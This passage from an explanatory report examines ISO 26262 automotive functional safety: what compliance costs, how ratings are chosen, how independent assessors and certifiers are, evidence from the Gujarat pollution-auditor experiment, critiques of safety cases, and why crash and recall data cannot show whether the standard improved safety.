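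Flexible parts are harder to verify in advance. Customers may use any combination of a part's settings, so the supplier should test every combination or justify leaving some out, according to *A Semi-Formal Verification Methodology for Efficient Configuration Coverage* (2024). A part with ten on-off options has 1,024 combinations.

Siemens noted before the revision that the first edition had rules for hardware but no specific guidelines for semiconductors. Chips had grown from a few hundred thousand logic gates in an engine microcontroller towards a billion in a chip for automated driving. Chip makers license much of such a chip's design from other companies, in blocks the industry calls intellectual property (IP). A block's designer is even further from the carmaker in the supply chain than the chip maker is, and each company has to pass its assumptions on to the next. The 2018 edition added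 Part 11 to explain how to apply the standard to semiconductors. Shuler (2019), in *ISO 26262:2018, 2nd Edition*, thought the new edition was clearer about designs that use IP and work that several companies share. Shuler was a member of the ISO working group and worked for a company that sells IP.

Carmakers reuse safety work too. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) proposes grouping similar variants of a vehicle and doing the later safety work on only a few from each group. This could save a lot of effort, as long as the other variants have no hazards that the chosen ones lack.

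### Choosing a rating with the cost in mind

The rating determines much of the cost, so companies have a reason to consider cost when they choose it. ASIL decomposition is a permitted way to do this. An ASIL D requirement can be split into B and B, or into D and QM, and which is cheaper depends on how steeply costs rise from one rating to the next. In *Exploring the Impact of Different Cost Heuristics*, Azevedo, Parker and colleagues found no agreed rule for how costs rise. They borrowed one from a LinkedIn forum for ISO 26262 engineers, where someone had suggested that the step from ASIL B to C costs more than the step from A to B or from C to D.

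The researchers turned this suggestion into two made-up price lists. On the first, a QM part costs 0, an ASIL B part 20 and an ASIL D part 50, so two ASIL B parts (40) are cheaper than an ASIL D part with a QM part (50). The second list assumes that the most expensive step is going from no safety work to some. An ASIL B part then costs 30 and an ASIL D part 55, so two ASIL B parts (60) are more expensive than an ASIL D part with a QM part (55). The researchers used software to apply both lists to an electric brake with 24 possible failures, which allow about 60 million billion combinations of ratings. The cheapest design on the first list was not among the four cheapest on the second. A guess about costs can therefore determine how carefully engineers develop a part, even though all these designs satisfy the standard's arithmetic.

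Companies can also avoid the cost by rating a hazard QM instead of giving it an ASIL. A respondent to Automotive IQ's 2013 survey wrote that customers knew safety requirements would raise costs and so tried to avoid any rating above QM. This is one anonymous comment, but the incentive exists, because by Solcept's factors ASIL A takes two-thirds more effort than QM. A QM rating may be correct, and an outsider would need the carmaker's hazard analysis to tell whether it was chosen honestly or to save money.

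Other customers ask for too much, such as ASIL D components that they can use anywhere. A third of respondents to Perforce's 2026 survey said they had to achieve ASIL D. Buying one ASIL D part for every purpose saves a carmaker from managing several versions, and a supplier may also prefer to develop only one. But the extra production cost then applies to every chip, including those for seat heaters, which don't need ASIL D. If ASIL D added $5 million to a chip's development and 50 cents to the production of each one, the development cost would be 25 cents per chip over 20 million chips and would keep falling as sales grew, while the production cost would stay at 50 cents.

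Analog Devices' *Dysfunctional Safety* describes a tier 1 supplier that set out to develop every component of an electric vehicle's control system to ASIL D. A risk analysis showed that ASIL B was enough for some of them, and developing those to the lower level cut development costs by 20 per cent and the schedule by six months. Analog Devices does not name the supplier or explain how it calculated the savings. It also warns that excessive caution can distract a team from more likely failures. A team that prepares for all of a battery's temperature sensors failing at once, for example, may neglect a sensor that slowly becomes less accurate.

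### Which costs bought safety

Extra hardware has the clearest connection to safety. Error-correcting memory can repair a bit flipped by radiation while the car is moving, even if the memory is poorly documented. Testing also improves the product if engineers fix what they find. Failure analysis produces figures for the safety case, but it can also change a design, as it did at Siemens Automotive before the standard existed.

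The value of a document depends on when people write it and who reads it. Linking requirements to tests can reveal a missing test while there is time to add it. If someone creates the links the week before an assessment just to complete the file, the company pays about the same but the product doesn't change. Validating a compiler adds little protection if the team's own tests would expose its errors anyway. A supplier's safety manual is useful only if the customer compares it with the actual system. But evidence that changes nothing in the product can still help a carmaker decide which suppliers to trust.

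Thorough evidence can also miss the danger. David Fritz of Siemens Digital Industries Software told Semiconductor Engineering that companies test the areas the standard specifies and hand over the results. "Do we know where the holes are?" he said. "No." Graydon and Holloway note that whether a carmaker fits electronic stability control at all may affect safety more than the standard's rules for designing it.

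Some participants at a 2014 workshop that the two researchers organised thought the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without a standard. For these teams, much of the extra cost would go toward showing other people that the software is safe. A weaker team might learn better methods from the same work, or might give up on safety-critical products, which could also protect the public. Nobody has published the costs and defects of both kinds of team, so we cannot tell how much of the industry's spending goes to safety and how much to evidence.

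Suppliers often defend the expense by comparing it with the cost of failure. *ISO 26262 compliance is not a costly overhead*, a guest article in Electronic Specifier from the chip maker u-blox, says that a failure in the field can cost ten times as much as one found during development, but gives no source for the figure. Even if the figure is right, it supports finding faults early, and only some of the work companies do for ISO 26262 finds faults.

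## Who checks compliance, and who pays them

Under ISO 26262, companies do most of the checking of their own safety work. The standard prescribes three checks, called confirmation measures, and specifies how independent each checker must be of the people who did the work.

### Three checks on the same project

Confirmation reviews cover key documents, such as the hazard analysis, the safety plan and the safety case. A reviewer of the electronic throttle's hazard analysis might ask why the team put heavy motorway traffic in exposure class E3 rather than E4.

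The functional safety audit covers the process. According to 42HOW's *EPB System Functional Safety Note (19)*, a Chinese guide to the 2018 edition, the auditor compares the team's work with its safety plan, checks that the required documents are available and examines the reasons for any step the team left out or changed. If the plan called for a formal inspection of the torque monitor's design, the auditor will look for a record of it.

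The functional safety assessor draws on both of these and also judges the product, for example whether the throttle's monitor would cut the torque in time. If the assessor recommends rejection or only conditional acceptance, the company can correct the faults and get another assessment.

These checks are in addition to the engineers' own verification. ISO's 2012 guideline gives the example of ASIL decomposition, in which engineers split a safety requirement between two independent parts. The engineers verify the resulting design against their safety concept, and the assessor can then confirm that they have justified treating the parts as independent.

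The amount of checking depends on the highest ASIL among the system's safety goals. ASIL C and D require an assessment. For ASIL B the standard only recommends one, though a company that skips it must justify this, according to Kugler Maag's *Assessment of functional safety according to ISO 26262:2018*. For ASIL A the standard makes no recommendation either way, but someone must still review the hazard analysis. That review matters because a company that rates a hazard too low may also avoid the assessment.

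An assessor who visits a supplier can reach only a limited conclusion, because functional safety depends on the complete system in the vehicle. The carmaker therefore appoints a final assessor, who uses the suppliers' results as evidence. If a tier 1 supplier is responsible for the whole system and its integration into the vehicle, that supplier appoints the final assessor instead. In both cases, the company that appoints the assessor also wants to sell the product.

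### How independent the checker must be

The standard has four levels of independence.

| Level | Who does the check |
|---|---|
| I0 | The company should do the check but doesn't have to. If it does, the checker must not be the person who did the work. |
| I1 | The company must do the check, using a different person. |
| I2 | The checker must come from a different team and have a different direct superior. |
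| I3 | The checker must come from a different department or organisation, with separate management, resources and authority over release. |

The functional safety assessor must come from another team at ASIL C, and from another department or outside the company at ASIL D. Kugler Maag adds that nobody may give the assessor instructions. Even at ASIL D, a carmaker can therefore use its own employee to assess a throttle whose failure could kill someone.

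The general standard, IEC 61508, also gives companies some flexibility in who does the checking. Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required* explains that a company's own unit can count as an "independent organization" if it has the right skills and its own management and resources. A small company, though, may need outsiders even for checks that only require a different person or department.

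An internal assessor knows the company's products and can look at unfinished work without negotiating a contract. But the assessor's manager and the project's manager eventually report to the same person, who may want the car released on schedule. An outside assessor is not part of that hierarchy but may want more work from the client. Separate reporting lines can also break down during a project. Intertek (2026), writing about IEC 61508, warns that many organisations discover gaps in independence late, when assessors may already be embedded in the teams they are supposed to assess. It gives no figures for how often this happens.

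None of these rules requires outside certification. Under the 2018 edition, a company that claims compliance must meet every requirement unless it can show that a requirement doesn't apply or someone has evaluated its reasons for departing from it (ISO, 2018). The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electronics industry association, similarly bases compliance on an accepted safety case and, at higher ASILs, an assessment. In Siemens' *The first ISO 26262 certified blog post!* (2016), the chip verification engineer Avidan Efody calls the standard "mute" about how certification should work and who the third party should be.

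### What the certificates cover

Outside firms sell certificates anyway. They include Germany's TÜV companies, exida, the Swiss testing group SGS, DNV of Norway and UL of the United States. TÜV NORD, for example, offers a first look at a client's shortcomings called "QuickCheck", as well as audits, confirmation reviews and assessments. Clients that pass the assessment can get a certificate. TÜV NORD employees also sit on the German committee for ISO 26262, so they help write the standard that their company is paid to apply.

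A certificate can cover a product, a development process, a software tool or a person's qualifications. A TÜV NORD certificate held by the car supplier HELLA applies only to the named firm and the specified product. It is valid only while the technical rules behind the test remain valid, and TÜV NORD can withdraw it earlier.

A process certificate doesn't guarantee that each product is as reliable as one with its own certificate, because a team with a good procedure can still skip part of it to meet a deadline. exida certified the process that Hyundai Mobis, a Korean car supplier, uses to develop semiconductors, from design to quality verification. Semicon Leaders Asia's *Hyundai Mobis Earns Top ISO 26262 Certification for Entire Semiconductor R&D Process* overstates this certificate's value by saying that chips designed through the process will be as reliable as chips with their own product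 certificates. Codasip's *Is safety and security certification important* (2024) notes that ISO 26262 focuses on audits of individual projects, whereas the related cybersecurity standard requires an audit of the whole organisation. Codasip, a processor designer with a process certificate from TÜV SÜD, thought the third edition of ISO 26262 might move closer to the cybersecurity approach.

Customers still have to do some qualification work themselves when a tool is certified, as Siemens reminds users of its Polarion software. Efody writes that people disagree about how useful certification is in practice, because certifiers are usually "somewhat disconnected" from how chip designers use tools.

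Certifiers also sell qualifications to engineers. TÜV NORD has a three-level programme whose first title is Functional Safety Certified Automotive Engineer, and its partner, the consultancy LHP, offers the programme in North America. These titles may help a carmaker choose an assessor, but they are not evidence that the assessor is independent.

No standard governs the wording of certificates. In *Partial Certs Complicate Auto Safety*, Moyer warns that ASIL D certificates for processors differ in how much they cover, even when they come from the same organisation. Suppose one chip's certificate covers its development process and calculated failure rates, while another's covers only the process. Both suppliers can advertise "ASIL D", but only the first chip has certified failure rates for a throttle team that needs them. Moyer still thinks certificates are useful summaries for comparing components,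 as long as buyers read them closely and perhaps talk to the supplier.

### Who checks the certifiers

National accreditation bodies, such as DAkkS in Germany, assess certifiers against general standards. ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, bars them from acting as consultants to the clients they certify. But accreditation covers only a stated scope, and ISO 26262 doesn't require certifiers to be accredited. Buyers therefore have to ask whether a particular certificate was issued under accreditation.

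It can be hard to tell advice from assessment. DNV's *Functional safety gap analysis for automotive* promises clients a "clear roadmap" and a "partnership approach", and describes the same service as independent. DNV's *Automotive functional safety assessment (ISO 26262)* offers training, gap analysis and independent assessment together. This isn't necessarily improper, since an auditor who finds a fault may also recommend an improvement. The conflict of interest becomes serious when a firm designs a solution and later judges whether it works. The independence levels don't clearly rule this out, because they mainly concern who manages the checker and who controls the product's release.

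It is also unclear how often certifiers refuse a certificate, or whether any of them publish refusals. A company that fails twice, corrects the faults and then passes can get the same certificate as one that passed the first time. If nearly every client eventually passes, the assessors may be lenient, or they may be strict and their clients fix every fault they find. Successes get more publicity than refusals. SGS-TÜV Saar certified the development process of the electronics maker Murata in February 2024, and Murata held a ceremony at its Kyoto headquarters that May, according to Murata (2024).

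### Why companies pay outsiders

Expertise is the best argument for an outside assessor. Someone who has examined thirty brake controllers may recognise a weak safety argument that a company's only safety specialist would miss. LHP points out that many start-ups have no quality department able to audit against the standard. LHP sells help with functional safety, so it benefits from saying this, but a company of twenty engineers plausibly can't staff a separate department to check its work.

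A certificate might also spare a supplier from repeated audits. Jama Software's *ISO 26262 Compliant vs. ISO 26262 Certified* says certification is becoming a criterion for choosing suppliers, while those that only declare themselves compliant may have to be audited. But SemiWiki, reporting the views of Kurt Shuler of Arteris IP, tells chip suppliers to expect customer audits even if they have certificates, because customers must prove that their suppliers follow the standard. Certificates therefore save less work than their sellers suggest, though a customer who repeats part of the assessment may catch a careless assessor.

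Assessors who want to stay in business need to protect their reputations, because suppliers have less reason to buy a firm's certificates if carmakers stop trusting them. But a client who is refused a certificate is displeased immediately, while a poor assessment can take years to cause an accident, and even then the public may never learn that the assessor missed something.

Research on credit ratings suggests that being paid by the companies they rate affects agencies' judgements. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the first agency plausibly had more business at stake.

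### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on the companies they audit. In the Indian state of Gujarat, a 1996 court ruling required highly polluting factories to hire an auditor every year. The auditor measured pollution on three visits and sent a report to the state regulator. The scheme had strong formal safeguards. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for inaccurate reports.

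Nobody involved trusted the audit reports. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently saved money by skipping some of the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four changes:

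- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the auditor's.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

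Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked factories that had stayed under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these factories met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good.

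Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as compliant. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations under the new one, so hiring more honest firms does not fully explain the improvement.

Factories in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of factories in the old system. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty factories in the old system, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

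The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator punished them hardest. Factories that exceeded a limit more than tenfold faced a closure notice or the loss of their electricity or water in over 70 per cent of cases, compared with under 10 per cent for factories that exceeded it by less than 50 per cent. Accurate reports therefore put the worst polluters at much greater risk of these penalties.

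This is strong evidence that the way auditors are hired and paid can corrupt their reports, and that changing it can reduce harm. It is weaker evidence about which of the four changes mattered, because the researchers introduced the first three together and could not separate their effects. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the bonus helped, but that comparison was not randomised. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the researchers warned that the colleges might eventually collude with the auditors.

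### What a car or AI assessor could copy

The payment rules would be the easiest to copy. Carmakers could pay into a fund that hires assessors at a fixed rate, and AI companies could do the same for the outside evaluators who test their models. A carmaker could also choose and pay its suppliers' assessors itself. That would make the assessors independent of the suppliers, but someone else would still have to appoint the assessor for the carmaker's own final assessment.

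Random assignment is harder when few firms have the necessary skills. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, and each visit took about a day. An assessor of a brake system or an AI model may need months to understand it, and would see trade secrets. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when they need time to get to know a client. A fund could draw a firm from a short list of qualified ones and keep it for a whole vehicle project or several generations of an AI model.

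Repeat checks work best when there is something definite to measure, as when two teams sample the same waste pipe. ASILs are less definite, because two competent engineers can honestly assign different ones to the same hazard. A second car assessor could still recalculate the hardware failure rates, rerun a sample of tests or, as Van Eikema Hommes proposed, do a separate hazard analysis. A second AI evaluator could repeat a test for dangerous abilities on the same version of the model, as long as the company gave both evaluators equal access. Repeating the test could expose false or careless reporting, but it would not help if the test itself were too weak.

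Accuracy bonuses depend on these repeat checks, so they would suit only the parts of an assessment that have a reasonably clear right answer. For matters of judgement, a bonus for agreeing with the second assessor might encourage both assessors to give the most conventional answer.

Independent assessors also need someone to act on their findings. Gujarat's regulator could shut a factory down, and a carmaker can refuse a supplier's part. If an assessor reports only to the company that wants to launch the product, that company can ignore an honest warning.

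## Whether the standard changed practice and made cars safer

Engineers disagree about whether the work ISO 26262 requires makes cars safer or mostly produces paperwork. Some of the sharpest critics help write safety rules or testify about them in court, and their complaints vary.

### The complaint about box-ticking

Banks (2018), in *Collected stopgap measures*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, complained that documents engineers write after the design is finished serve no purpose "other than allowing boxes to be ticked". Documents written earlier help engineers make design decisions. For example, a throttle team that analyses hazards in its first month can still add a second pedal sensor. If it waits until the last month, when the factory has ordered its parts, it has a strong reason to conclude that one sensor is enough.

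Another subscriber in the same *Collected stopgap measures* thread disagreed, saying that a team that documents its work late still has to reconstruct the argument that the system is safe, and that the assessor will reject the system if the argument fails. The subscriber conceded that this depends on the assessor's criteria. It also depends on whether the company will accept a rejection so close to launch.

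The second complaint is about how people apply coding rules. In *Koopman replies to concerns over Toyota UA case*, Banks (2018), who belongs to the working group behind MISRA C, wrote that too many quality assurance staff put aside common sense and apply rules with "blind adherence and a tick-box mentality". Banks's example was the frequent demand for 100 per cent compliance with no exceptions. MISRA C allows exceptions if programmers justify them, but Banks added that some industries and countries have a "cultural issue" with using them. A programmer who can't record an exception may have to rewrite working code, and could introduce a mistake.

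Jones (2018) gave an economic explanation in the same discussion, saying that people who apply rules blindly "are cheaper to employ". An engineer who can judge whether an exception is safe costs more than someone who only counts violations.

The count may not mean much either. Gleirscher (2018) told the list about running several automatic code checkers on medium-sized programs. Far fewer than 1 per cent of the findings were critical, and someone usually had to read the code to tell which ones. The programs were not safety-critical, and the researchers had not matched the checkers' rules to MISRA's, so the figure doesn't apply directly to cars. Gleirscher still considered the tools more useful than not.

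The third complaint is Nancy Leveson's warning that people who write a safety case look for evidence that the system is safe. In testimony published as the MIT Energy Initiative's *risk management in the oil and gas industry*, Leveson described a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it so. Her example was the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. According to the accident report, the use of safety cases was a major contributor to the loss and had created a "culture of paper safety". The Nimrod accident shows that this can happen, but not how often it happens in car companies.

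Suppose the throttle team wants to show that its monitor will always cut the torque in time. The team collects a hundred tests in which it did, and the evidence looks convincing. Someone trying to prove the opposite would ask whether the monitor and the main processor share a power supply, and might find one fault that disables both. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) accepts that a good safety case must also examine why a system may be unsafe. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) is more pessimistic. It lists ISO 26262 among the standards that require a safety case, and reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write one free of confirmation bias.

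Leveson doubts that reviewers can solve the problem. *The Next Accident Awaits* (Leveson, 2014) describes a new air traffic control standard that a long list of American and European experts produced and vetted. Its supporting analysis left out important cases that Leveson's project easily found, and its probabilities came "from thin air". Leveson therefore prefers standards that prescribe specific tasks, such as the American military's MIL-STD-882, over those that set a goal and require the company to argue that it has met it. Andrew Rae of the University of York, writing in the same exchange, thought an explicit argument could help where a standard leaves engineers a choice, because they have to justify their choice.

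These critics would change ISO 26262 in different directions. Leveson wants more prescribed tasks, while Banks has watched people follow prescribed rules without thinking. The standard already combines the two approaches by prescribing a long list of tasks and then requiring a safety case. Making it stricter would address Leveson's worry but probably make Banks's worse. Wijen described the same trade-off in sustainability standards.

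*Automotive Safety Practices vs. Accepted Principles* (Koopman, 2018) draws on engineering documents and source code from lawsuits over cars of the 2000 to 2010 model years. Philip Koopman, who was an expert witness against Toyota, found that some carmakers had not followed MISRA's software guidelines. He also found that designers dismissed some kinds of fault as unrealistic, although researchers had recorded counterintuitive faults in real systems. He concluded that parts of the industry had not caught up with software safety engineering at least until ISO 26262 appeared, and that adoption of the standard was taking time.

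Cars that end up in lawsuits are not a representative sample, and Koopman disclosed that he was still involved in litigation concerning Toyota and Ford. But the evidence affects how much weight to give the other complaints. A hazard analysis written to satisfy an assessor is worse than one written to guide a design, though it may be an improvement for a company that would otherwise have written none.

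### What its defenders say has improved

Defenders of ISO 26262 say that it gave engineers a shared language. *Why and How to Balance Alignment and Diversity of Requirements Engineering Practices* (2020) offers some support. Three interviewees, from a carmaker, a supplier and a tool supplier, stressed that companies used common methods to comply with the standard. One said it was necessary to "formalize a lot of information", and another described strict processes that everyone in the company had to follow in the same way. The supplier also wanted its safety documents to be consistent so that it could communicate them to customers. Three people are too few to show how common this is, but their description fits what carmakers put in their contracts.

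A second claimed benefit is that engineers look for hazards earlier. *Review and Assessment of the ISO 26262 Draft Road Vehicle* listed the standard's framework for eliminating hazards early in design as a strength. But this describes the standard's text, and Banks disputes whether teams still address hazards early when a project is late.

The standard also makes companies agree on who does what. *Safety Practice and its Practitioners* (Gleirscher and Nyokabi, 2018), a survey across many industries, gives some idea of how clear duties affect safety work. When safety practitioners were asked whether their organisations clearly defined their role, 56 said yes and 30 said no. Thirteen of those with a clear role said it gave them clear responsibilities, authority and ways to escalate a problem, but two said it let other engineers leave safety entirely to the safety team. Something similar can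 happen between companies if a carmaker treats a signed agreement as a reason to stop inspecting its supplier's parts.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins give a more qualified defence in *Safety Cases*. They work at the University of York, where researchers developed much of the modern method for writing safety cases. They reject some criticisms as based on false premises, such as that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. But they take confirmation bias seriously, and think the evidence that safety cases are worth their cost is poor.

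A weak safety case also doesn't prove that the product is dangerous. A contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), another thread on the mailing list, pointed out that some systems are acceptably safe even though the argument for them has many gaps. A reviewer who finds a badly argued safety case for a throttle has learned about the company's reasoning, but still has to examine the throttle to judge whether it is safe.

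### What practitioners report about their work

Companies keep their safety cases confidential, so researchers mostly interview the people who write and review them. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) reports interviews with 19 practitioners, nine of whom had worked on assurance cases in the car industry. ("Assurance case" is a broader term that also covers arguments about qualities such as security.) Thirteen of the 19 were in North America. The researchers recruited people they knew professionally, all of whom had volunteered, so the participants were probably more committed to the method than most engineers.

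Most of the 19 participants gave several reasons for preparing safety cases. Twelve said that they or their organisations did so to comply with a standard, regulation or contract, and twelve said they did so to set out their safety arguments in an organised way. One participant at first wrote a safety case only because the standard required it, but later came to think it much more important than that. This is slight evidence that a requirement need not remain a formality.

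All 19 had their cases reviewed in some way, and 12 had also used "defeaters", which are written reasons why a claim might be false. For the throttle monitor, a defeater might be "unless the monitor and the main processor lose power together". The team then has to find evidence against the doubt, change the design or admit that the doubt remains. This gives engineers a reason to look for the reasons for doubt that a conventional safety case tends to leave out.

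One participant's organisation had produced safety cases for several releases of its product before trying this method, which exposed about 25 problems that nobody there had seen. The team could fix some immediately, but about 12 were not easy to fix. The earlier safety cases had missed these problems, as Leveson would expect, but the organisation found them by writing a better safety case, so the example supports both sides of the argument. The interview study doesn't identify the product, so it may not have been a car.

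Only six participants said they had used the results of such checks to support a decision to deploy a system, while fourteen had used them to communicate with managers, customers or others with an interest in the system. Six may be an undercount, because the questions were open-ended and participants may not have mentioned every use. But if companies had routinely used the checks to decide whether to sell a product, more than a third of the participants would probably have mentioned it.

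An earlier study gives a rough idea of what the car industry expected from safety cases. In 2008, three years before the first edition of ISO 26262, Törner and Öhman interviewed ten engineers at three Swedish automotive companies. As Diemert and colleagues summarise it, the engineers thought safety cases would help them organise technical information, communicate, and decide how much risk was acceptable. They also expected more work, because a safety case would not replace anything they already did. They worried about legal liability, and about suppliers withholding technical details to protect their intellectual property.

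Communication was still a major use of safety cases in 2024, and extra work was still a common objection. Thirteen of the 19 participants named it as a barrier to checking a case thoroughly. Compliance seems to have become a more important motive, as one would expect once standards required safety cases. The comparison can't show whether practice improved, because the two studies differed in their questions, participants and countries, and partly in the industries they covered.

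Other studies are similar in size and rely just as much on self-reports. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) is based on nine interviews. Its participants also found assurance cases useful for communication, but had trouble with large ones and with finding enough expertise. A 2022 questionnaire by Almendra and colleagues, with 31 respondents, found that organisations create safety cases because of regulations or their own requirements.

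The survey by Gleirscher and Nyokabi is larger, with 124 respondents in the summer of 2017, though only 93 finished it. For every industry in the survey, at least half of those who gave a rating thought the available standards and methods were only slightly adequate or not adequate for ensuring safety. More than a third said economic factors often strongly influence how their organisations handle hazards. One respondent complained of a general perception that safety is "only paper work", another of concern shifting from assessment to compliance, and a third of "general ISO 26262 standard ignorance". The researchers advertised the survey in online groups, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer.

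Evidence from real projects would be better, and some exists. Carmakers often rate their suppliers under Automotive SPICE, a separate standard for software development processes, and assessors examine project documents and interview staff. In *System and Software Testing in Automotive*, Falcini and Lami looked for recurring weaknesses in testing across 13 of their own assessments from 2018 to 2020. The assessments covered 23 projects, some of which had to comply with ISO 26262. Falcini and Lami warn that their sample is not statistically representative, and note that the industry carries out hundreds of these assessments every year but publishes very little about them, perhaps because of confidentiality. If carmakers pooled their results from before and after 2011, researchers could at least check whether suppliers had started testing their software more thoroughly.

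### Why crash and recall records do not answer the question

No published study appears to have isolated the effect of ISO 26262 on crashes, injuries or recalls. The first obstacle is that official records seldom identify electronic faults. NHTSA's recall database summarises each defect, but manufacturers often describe defects only in general terms, and someone has to read and classify the entries by hand to find those caused by electronics. The agency's database of fatal crashes has over 100 coded items per crash, drawn from police reports, driving licences, coroners' reports and other state records. These items were not designed to identify software faults, and a police officer at the scene cannot see that a processor briefly sent the wrong torque command.

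Investigators who look more closely also have trouble. A fault that happens once may not happen again when they test the car. According to Koopman, they often rule out a throttle malfunction because the car's computer stored no fault code, even though the diagnostics miss some faults. Many cars have an event data recorder, which stores information such as speed and pedal position from the few seconds before a crash. But some of those data may come from the computer that malfunctioned.

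Gleirscher had met the same difficulty in earlier research on more than 370 reports of accidents and incidents in aviation, cars and railways. Gleirscher and Nyokabi recount that the reports listed human errors and specification mistakes as causes more often than programming errors. That would fit Leveson's view that flawed requirements cause most software accidents. But the reports, including many on cars, contained little about subtle causes, so they may have missed programming errors that left no trace.

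Even with good records, the standard's effect might be too small to detect. American police report close to six million crashes a year. If electronic malfunctions caused one in a thousand of them and the standard prevented half of those, it would prevent 3,000 crashes a year, some of them fatal, but reduce the national total by only 0.05 per cent. A mild winter or a rise in fuel prices could easily change the total by more.

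Researchers also lack a good comparison group. By 2015 most carmakers had begun to follow the standard's principles, and any that had not would probably differ from the rest in other ways, such as size or the age of their designs. Adoption was gradual. A car that went on sale in 2013 may have had an electronic design from before 2011, and it could stay on the road for well over a decade.

The number of recalls a year in the United States rose from 222 in 1993 to 803 in 2014, according to NHTSA. The last part of that rise should not be blamed on ISO 26262, because cars contained more software that could go wrong and companies may also have become quicker to report defects. Some software recalls also have causes other than the malfunctions the standard covers. In 2015, for example, a manufacturer recalled up to 1.4 million vehicles after security researchers showed that they could attack one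 remotely.

A fall in warranty claims or road deaths since 2011 would not show that the standard works. Automatic emergency braking, for example, can prevent crashes that drivers would otherwise cause, but it also adds electronics that can fail. A carmaker could therefore have fewer crashes but more electronic faults.

Trucks are an imperfect comparison for cars. The standard did not cover them until 2018, so researchers could check whether electronic faults fell faster in cars than in trucks between 2011 and 2018. But suppliers that sold to both industries were already applying the standard to some truck parts, and researchers would still have to sort the recall records by hand. Warranty records are more promising. A supplier that moved its products to ISO 26262 one at a time could check whether faults fell more in those products than in the ones it had not yet moved, though it would have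 little reason to publish a disappointing result.

The lack of data also makes it harder to get more data. American agencies must show that a new safety rule is worth its cost. Koopman argues that a rule on car software would appear to have little benefit, because investigators have officially attributed very few deaths to software. Better records might change that calculation, but paying for them is hard to justify while the problem looks small.

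The evidence is no better for safety cases in general. Habli and colleagues call the published accounts of large projects that used safety cases little more than detailed anecdotes. They also argue that a safety case is very likely to affect safety, for better or worse, because the money for it probably comes out of other safety work. If a car supplier spends 2,000 hours on a safety case instead of on testing, it might prevent more harm or less, and nobody has measured which.

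### Voluntary standards with results that researchers could count

Researchers know more about the effects of some other voluntary standards, mainly because they could measure pollution or injuries at each company and compare adopters with non-adopters. The results vary.

Responsible Care is the least encouraging example. The American chemical industry's trade association introduced this programme of safety and environmental codes after the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) used the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government to compare members with other chemical companies. Members improved more slowly, and King and Lenox found no evidence that the programme made them improve faster. The association did not at that time require outside checks or publicly punish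 members that ignored the codes, so a company with a poor record could join to improve its reputation and change very little.

ISO 9001, a general standard for quality management, did somewhat better. Companies that want a certificate must pass an outside audit. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared adopters with similar non-adopters among nearly 1,000 Californian companies. The adopters were much more likely to survive, and the survivors' sales, employment and wages grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. The commercial benefits were much clearer than any benefit to safety. Matching makes the comparison fairer, but it can't rule out that better managers were more likely to adopt the standard.

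*Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) compared facilities certified to ISO 14001, a standard for managing a company's effects on the environment. Facilities that put its requirements into practice thoroughly had better environmental results than those that did so poorly, but customers could not have seen this difference from the certificate alone.

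Part of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the schemes. Responsible Care had no outside auditors, while both ISO standards did. ISO 9001 is about making products consistent, so there was no strong reason to expect it to greatly reduce injuries. An average can also hide a real effect if half the companies follow a standard carefully and the other half only get the certificate.

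Like Responsible Care, ISO 26262 lets companies do most of their own checking, but a supplier that does the work badly can lose a contract, which is a stronger penalty than Responsible Care had. Unlike ISO 9001, it is specifically about safety. The ISO 14001 result is probably the most relevant to car buyers and regulators, because it suggests that the number of companies claiming to follow ISO 26262 is a poor measure of how much good the standard does.

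### The car industry by the four tests

The standard has changed some designs and decisions, most clearly in hardware. Chip makers sell lockstep processors and safety manuals to customers that follow ISO 26262, and the standard's safety ratings affect how much companies spend on each part. These examples suggest that the standard produces more than paperwork. But some of the techniques, such as the E-Gas torque monitor, are older than the standard, and when Scania tried out the standard, it mainly lacked documentation. Companies that were already careful may have changed mostly their record-keeping. The effect on software is less certain, because most of the evidence comes from engineers describing their own work.

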